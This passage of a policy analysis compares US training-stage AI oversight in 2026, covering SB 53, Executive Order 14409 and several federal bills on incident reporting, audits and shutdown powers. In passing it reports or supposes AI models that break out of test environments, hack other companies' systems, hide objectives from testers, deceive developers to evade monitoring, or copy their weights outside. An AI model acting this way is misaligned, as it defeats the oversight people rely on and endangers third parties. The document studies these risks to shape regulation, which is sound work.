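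But the government would learn very little from these commitments. None of them requires a company to publish the auditor's findings or send them to an agency. SB 1047 would have required a published audit report every year, while the accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. Companies will also write the minimum standards themselves. The Associated Press found in November that the administration had not explained how it would monitor compliance, and Trump has described the arrangement as "tremendous self-policing".

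Incidents may be an exception. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October the task force told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". This instruction is the closest federal equivalent to SB 1047's incident reports. It could work well for a dramatic incident like the break-in at Hugging Face, but probably less well for an ambiguous warning like the one OpenAI's staff noticed in May, because a company with no legal deadline can take weeks to decide whether it has anything to report.

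### Testing a model or reading about it

Supporters of the new channels can fairly argue that access to a finished model is more useful than a report about it. An official reading a report cannot easily tell whether a reassuring result came from a safe model or a poor test. A government tester with access can try things the developer never thought of, and the NSA, unlike any company, can use classified knowledge of real attacks. The Congressional Research Service says such reviews may help agencies detect vulnerabilities and possible abuses earlier.

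What testers can find depends on how much access they have to a model and for how long. The experiment by Marks and colleagues suggests that testers without a model's weights or training data can miss a hidden objective, and METR's study of Anthropic's research took 11 weeks. Thirty days is enough to run a prepared set of cyber tests, but probably too short to find a flaw that the model conceals.

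The objection to voluntary access is that the government learns of a model only when its developer chooses. Suppose a company starts training a model on 1 March 2027, finishes on 1 June, lets its engineers use it from 10 June and plans to give it to trusted partners on 1 October. If BIS's rule were in force and the run were above the threshold, the company would have had to declare it by 15 October 2026, four and a half months before training. Under Executive Order 14409, the government's 30 days would begin on 1 September 2027. By then the engineers would have been using the model for almost 12 weeks, and the government might first hear of it ten and a half months later than under BIS's rule.

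The company could approach the government sooner, since the order lets developers ask about models under development. Many developers probably would, because they want good relations with the agencies that buy from them. Anthropic and OpenAI volunteered their cryptographic discoveries.

The gap is wider for a model that its developer never intends to release. The internal OpenAI research model involved in the Hugging Face break-in had no planned release from which to count back 30 days, and the Commerce Department's agreements might not have covered it either. BIS's rule would at least have required OpenAI to give notice of the model's training run, if the run was large enough.

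A company can legally decline to take part in a voluntary scheme, whereas lying to a federal agency is a crime. Defenders of the voluntary approach can answer that the order's notices depended on developers too, and that a company willing to hide a model could have lied to BIS. The Congressional Research Service points out that a voluntary scheme has gaps if major developers stay out. A legal duty would matter most for a company with no federal contracts and little concern for its reputation in Washington.

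Mandatory notices and voluntary testing would work better together, because a short notice would tell officials which models to ask to test. The government could find out how much it misses without notices by recording four dates for each new frontier model: when training began, when the company's staff first used the model for real work, when officials first heard of it and when they could first test it. If officials usually heard of models before that first internal use, mandatory notices would add little for companies that cooperate, but the case for notices would be much stronger if officials usually heard months afterward.

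### What the new channels replaced

The table compares the reporting duties under Biden's order with the public terms of the later channels. The unpublished framework may include terms that are not in Executive Order 14409.

| | Biden's order | Commerce testing agreements | Executive Order 14409 | September accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Planned training runs | Reported to Commerce | Not covered | Only if the developer asks about a model under development | Not covered |
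| Security of the weights | Reported to Commerce | Not covered | No report, but a separate memorandum offers help | No specific commitment |
| Red-team results | Companies reported the tests they had run | Government runs its own tests | Government runs classified cyber tests | External auditor monitors safety |
| Cluster locations | Reported to Commerce | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
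| Models never released | Covered if large enough | Probably not covered | No review period without a planned release | Covered if companies apply their controls internally |
| Who sees the results | Commerce, in confidence | CAISSI and White House officials | NSA and other agencies | Company boards |

Red-team testing is the one subject on which the government may now learn more than it did before, at least about cyberattacks. The government has lost the most information about hardware, since no later channel replaced the cluster reports. Officials can probably locate most large datacenters from power connections and construction permits, but they would find it harder to learn how much computing power each one can devote to a single training run, or which developer is renting it. BIS could have checked that information against the runs companies declared, but officials who see only the models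 that developers bring them cannot.

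## Which training-stage duties later laws and bills took up

By December 2026 California had enacted weaker versions of several SB 1047 duties, and members of Congress had proposed stronger versions of others. But California, New York and the federal government still let developers start a training run without announcing it, and none requires developers to be able to shut a model down.

The main law in force is SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or has started training one and intends to use that many. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. BIS's rule and SB 1047 had left unclear whether developers had to add these stages together. SB 53 has no $100 million cost condition, but most of its duties apply only to a "large"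 developer, one that earned more than $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates.

Suppose a company raises $3 billion from investors, earns $100 million from other products, and trains a model with 5 × 10^26 operations only for its own use. SB 1047 would have required security measures, a safety protocol and a shutdown capability before training. Because its revenue is too low to meet SB 53's revenue test, the company needs no safety plan under that law and does not have to assess the risks of using the model internally. It still has to report certain serious incidents and protect some employees who warn of dangers.

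For large developers, SB 53 kept the published safety plan and added regular summaries of risk from internal use. It dropped the shutdown capability, the yearly audit, the checks on cloud customers and the ban on using models that pose an unreasonable risk. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

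### The federal bills

The FRONTIER Act began in June 2026 as part of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The draft would have overridden state laws that specifically regulated AI model development for three years, according to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A state duty that begins before training would have been an obvious candidate for override. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) noted that the clause could override three existing state laws on frontier developers.

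On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, H.R. 9925, with a narrower override. The bill had a threshold of 10^26 operations and additional tiers based on spending (Parshall, 2026, *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*). Unlike SB 53's revenue test, a spending test can cover a company that sells nothing. Trahan released a summary of a revised version on 19 November, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service.

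Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. The bill would create a licensing system requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer.

The third bill, the SAFE AI Act, comes from Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican. They published an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft on 2 December. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three because it would place government evaluators inside AI companies, require models to meet government standards, and hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

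The AI Kill Switch Act, a narrower bill, covers only shutdown. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July.

| Bill | When its main duties apply | Power to stop a model | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | To developers above 10^26 operations, with more duties for bigger spenders (July version) | Commerce could suspend a model's development or deployment if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk (July version) | July version introduced in the House; summary of a revised version published |
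| MONITOR Act | Before release | The government could refuse approval | Announced in the Senate on 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Before internal or external deployment | Commerce could block a release or issue an emergency order to halt | Discussion draft |
| AI Kill Switch Act | While a developer has one of the most powerful systems | Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies | Introduced in the House |

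### Notice of a planned run, and checks on clusters

SB 53 does not require companies to notify the state of a training run, however large. The July version of the FRONTIER Act included a registry of developers, according to Parshall, so Commerce would at least have known which companies to ask. A list of companies is still less useful than BIS's quarterly notices of particular runs.

The nearest equivalent in force is the European Union's AI Act, which requires a company to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model will meet the threshold of 10^25 operations. Because developers plan their compute in advance, that notice can be due before training ends. But the Act mainly concerns models that companies put on the European market, so it may not cover a model that an American company keeps internal.

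Later laws and bills have taken up the duties on clusters least. SB 53 requires neither the hardware reports in Biden's order nor the customer checks in SB 1047, and the comparison by Hashim and colleagues mentions nothing like them in the three federal bills. The SAFE draft could bring back some of these duties indirectly. It would let the Commerce Department's AI testing center make companies set and keep to limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models", which would presumably include computing power. To enforce such a limit, the center would need to know how much computing power each company had and how the company was using it.

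### Security and the plan written before training

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how it secures unreleased model weights against theft and tampering by insiders or outsiders. A company can comply by carrying out a modest security plan, whereas SB 1047 would have required protections that matched the risk.

The law also requires one framework for the whole company, while SB 1047 required a protocol for each covered model. This difference matters less for an established developer, whose framework is already in force when it starts its next training run. But a company training its first large model becomes a frontier developer only when it starts training, so the law does not require it to write a framework beforehand. The law leaves the framework's contents to each company, which is close to what Anthropic asked for in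 July 2024.

The federal bills differ most on whether the government would set safety standards. The FRONTIER Act would require safety frameworks from the largest developers but set no binding federal safety standards, while the SAFE draft would have the government write the standards. In a September letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and other organizations asked Congress to let "the government, not AI companies," set enforceable standards (ARI 2026). A federal standard could cover the security of weights during training, but only if the regulator wrote it to apply that early.

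The penalties also differ widely. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation. The July FRONTIER Act allowed up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). If a company ignored its own security plan throughout a 60-day training run and a court treated this as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $1 million in California and $60 million under the federal bill. SB 1047 would have allowed up to $20 million for a first violation involving a model trained with $200 million of compute, but only after harm or an imminent threat.

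### Who could order a shutdown

SB 1047 required developers to be able to carry out a full shutdown but mostly left the decision to shut down to their own protocols. The AI Kill Switch Act would require a similar capability and let an official order its use. Developers of the most powerful systems would have to be able to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down", according to Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Throttling is a sensible addition because slowing a model down may be safer than cutting it off when a hospital or power company depends on it.

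Under a bipartisan bill, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The department would consult the Commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence.

Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* explains that, under the act's emergency power, the Commerce secretary could suspend a model's development as well as its deployment if the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. Neither Executive Order 14110 nor SB 1047 gave an official that power without a court order.

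However, the secretary could hardly use this power to prevent a training run from starting, because "imminent" is a demanding condition. The power would suit a case in which a partly trained model had copied its weights to outside computers, but not one in which a company was about to train a dangerous model with poor security, which duties before training are meant to prevent.

A shutdown power is also much less useful without prompt incident reports, because an official has to know about an emergency before ordering anyone to stop. For example, Homeland Security could not have overruled OpenAI's staff before the Hugging Face break-in unless it had heard about the alert they decided not to act on.

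The break-in also led to calls for prevention. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, argued for adding containment language to the bill and for a committee vote on it in September (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). SB 1047's security requirement had largely left out containment, which matters most during training and testing.

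### Assessment before internal use

SB 53 sets looser requirements in place of SB 1047's assessment before first use. A large developer's framework must explain how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The company must send summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

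Suppose a company sends a summary under SB 53 on 1 June and its engineers start using a new model on 10 June. The next summary is due on 1 September, almost 12 weeks after they start using the model. Under SB 1047, the company would have had to finish an assessment before 10 June and send the attorney general a statement by 10 July. SB 53 requires further summaries after the first, while SB 1047 might have required only one statement for an internal model. The summaries are exempt from public records requests, so outsiders cannot judge how thorough they are.

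Much of SB 53's effect will depend on how firmly California applies it. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, that the state's choices in implementing the law will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. One early choice is how much detail the Office of Emergency Services expects in a company's summary. A summary would be useful if it named the tests, the results and the staff who can use the model, but not if it only stated that the company considers the risk low.

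The SAFE draft would go well beyond SB 1047 on testing. According to Hashim and colleagues, government evaluators inside the companies would test models before both internal and external deployment, so officials would no longer have to rely on developers' accounts of their own tests. Maloy's description of the aim is slightly different. He writes that companies should show they have done their homework "before those systems go into wide use" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). Wide use comes later than internal deployment, so this is among the provisions most worth watching as the sponsors revise the text.

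Unlike the SAFE draft, the MONITOR Act would require a license, but only to release a model. A company that did not release its best model would apparently not need one. The FRONTIER Act might cover internal models, since its auditors would examine the company as well as its products. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment expects this to give "actual insight into labs-as-entities and their internal deployments", according to *What They're Saying*, in which Trahan's office collected reactions to the July bill.

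Even the SAFE draft would leave the training stage, where OpenAI's troubles began, largely to the developer unless the regulator used its broader powers.

### Incident reports and audits

SB 53's incident reporting rules are weaker than SB 1047's, mainly because they cover fewer incidents. SB 1047 would have required developers to report the theft of a model's weights if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, while SB 53 covers theft or unauthorized access only if it results in death or bodily injury. SB 53 also extended the usual deadline to 15 days, the period Anthropic had requested for SB 1047, but developers must report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

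A company whose half-trained model is stolen may therefore have nothing to report until somebody uses the model to hurt people. Loss of control is likewise reportable only if people are hurt. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around monitoring if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so if it qualified at all, it would probably have been only under this last provision.

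SB 53 also protects fewer whistleblowers. SB 1047 would have protected any employee, while SB 53 covers only those whose work is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. That could exclude an ordinary engineer, who may be the first to notice a problem in a training run.

The July FRONTIER Act returned to a 72-hour deadline and required developers of any size to report to Commerce. A federal deadline would be useful mainly if it came with a better definition of what must be reported. Ideally, developers would have to report any theft of a frontier model's weights and any case in which a model gained access to an outside system without permission, whether or not anyone was harmed. Neither rule requires difficult judgments about catastrophic risk, and OpenAI's staff could have applied the second in May.

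SB 53 requires no audits, but the federal bills would bring them back in a stronger form. Policy Gradients explains that under the July FRONTIER Act, a large developer would need certification that it followed its chosen framework, and for very large developers an independent verification organization would also judge whether their safety practices were adequate. That judgment goes beyond SB 1047's compliance audits and is much harder to make.

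If developers hire and pay their own verifiers, a verifier that finds too many problems may lose business. The FRONTIER Act would require the head of the Government Accountability Office to report every year on whether verifiers were independent of the AI industry, evidently because of this risk. The SAFE draft avoids the problem by using government evaluators, but it would need far more of them than the Commerce Department's testing center can afford on its current budget.

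### AI's role in building new models

Recent proposals deal with automated AI research much more directly than Biden's order or SB 1047 did.

In October 2026 ARI proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models. According to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, the proposal was meant to give Washington a closer look at this work while the administration's Super Intelligence Force was still shaping its relationship with developers. Such a duty would cover the automated experiments between large training runs that BIS's proposed rule missed. Its value would depend on whether companies had to report figures that officials could compare.

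The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have the Commerce Department's testing center track how AI systems develop later models on their own. Rep. Whitesides's office presents the bill as a response to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, asked the government to support tools to pace automated AI development.

The SAFE draft would allow limits on AI development as well as monitoring. In the passages Hashim and colleagues quote, the center could require companies to specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on the inputs to development, and to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that the center could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Neither Biden's order nor SB 1047 limited how fast a company could improve its models.

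A limit on inputs would be easier to enforce than one on capabilities, because a regulator can count chip-hours, while estimates of the pace of progress vary widely with the method. Under the wording, companies also specify the bounds. If the center could not reject a bound as too loose, a company could comply by promising to grow no faster than it already planned.

California may act sooner. On 7 December state lawmakers introduced a package that would place a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and ensure there are emergency shutdown plans for unsafe systems, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). The shutdown plans resemble SB 1047's shutdown requirement, but the moratorium goes much further than that bill. Its effect would depend on how self-improvement is defined, since companies already use AI to write most of the code they use to train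 their next models.

### Debts to the earlier measures

Only some of these similarities have documented origins. SB 53's are the clearest, since Wiener wrote both that bill and SB 1047. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 APCP Analysis* (2025) set out SB 1047's main terms and quoted Newsom's veto message, so legislators could borrow from the earlier bill and avoid what had led to its veto. The analysis described SB 1047's risk assessments as due "before releasing the models" and did not mention there that they would also have been due before internal use.

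The think tank CSIS traced the high compute thresholds in later American bills to Biden's order. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) wrote that the FRONTIER Act "builds on state regulations in many ways". Hashim and colleagues see the MONITOR Act as formalizing the Trump administration's current approach. If so, its closest precedent is the voluntary review before release.

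The rest is mostly inference. The SAFE Act's sponsors justify it by citing the incidents of 2026, and Jacobs complained that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". Lieu and Moran introduced their bill days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). Their shutdown requirement looks a lot like SB 1047's, but the incident alone could explain it. However, some of the same people and groups are involved. Two of SB 1047's three sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode (formerly Encode Justice), signed ARI's September letter. Nathan Calvin, who worked on SB 1047 and is now Encode's general counsel, called the July FRONTIER Act "a step in the right direction" but said important issues remained.

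### Objections to the federal bills

The bills have changed most in response to the objection that they would override state laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the Great American AI Act the best federal framework yet proposed but "net-negative as written" because it would override so many state laws. After the sponsors narrowed the override, Bullock called the FRONTIER Act by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, though still flawed. AVERI wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. Hashim and colleagues report that none of the three current bills would override stronger state laws. California could therefore still pass something like SB 1047.

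This has a drawback for supporters of national rules. The July FRONTIER Act was meant to prevent a patchwork of state requirements (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026), and Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill. A September Senate draft combined a duty of care, a power to block unsafe models, and an override of state laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). By the end of that month, the Senate talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

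Others think the government should not direct how companies build models. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praised the July FRONTIER Act for relying on audits and disclosure "rather than micromanaging model development". On that view, the SAFE draft's bounds on growth would be a mistake. The July bill's emergency power over development is easier to reconcile with that view, because officials could use it only against an imminent catastrophe.

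Anthropic has proposed a narrower power to intervene. Its draft bill would let the government block a model's release or use only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), which summarizes Politico's reporting. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Because the power covers use as well as release, it might extend to models used only internally. Evaluators, whom the companies could pay, would have to report such a risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. The draft would also override some state laws. Its strict threshold would protect companies from officials who block models on weak evidence, but it would also prevent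 officials from acting on a serious risk a few months away.

Hashim and colleagues object most to the SAFE draft's schedule. The Commerce secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, they would begin on 1 September 2028, about six months after OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher. A regulator needs time to hire evaluators and write standards, but much less to set up an email address for notices of large training runs, so Congress could start that duty, and incident reporting, within weeks.

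The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will lapse. Democrats will control the next Congress, which improves the prospects of any bills that Trahan, Schiff, Jacobs and Beyer reintroduce. Those bills will still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override a veto.
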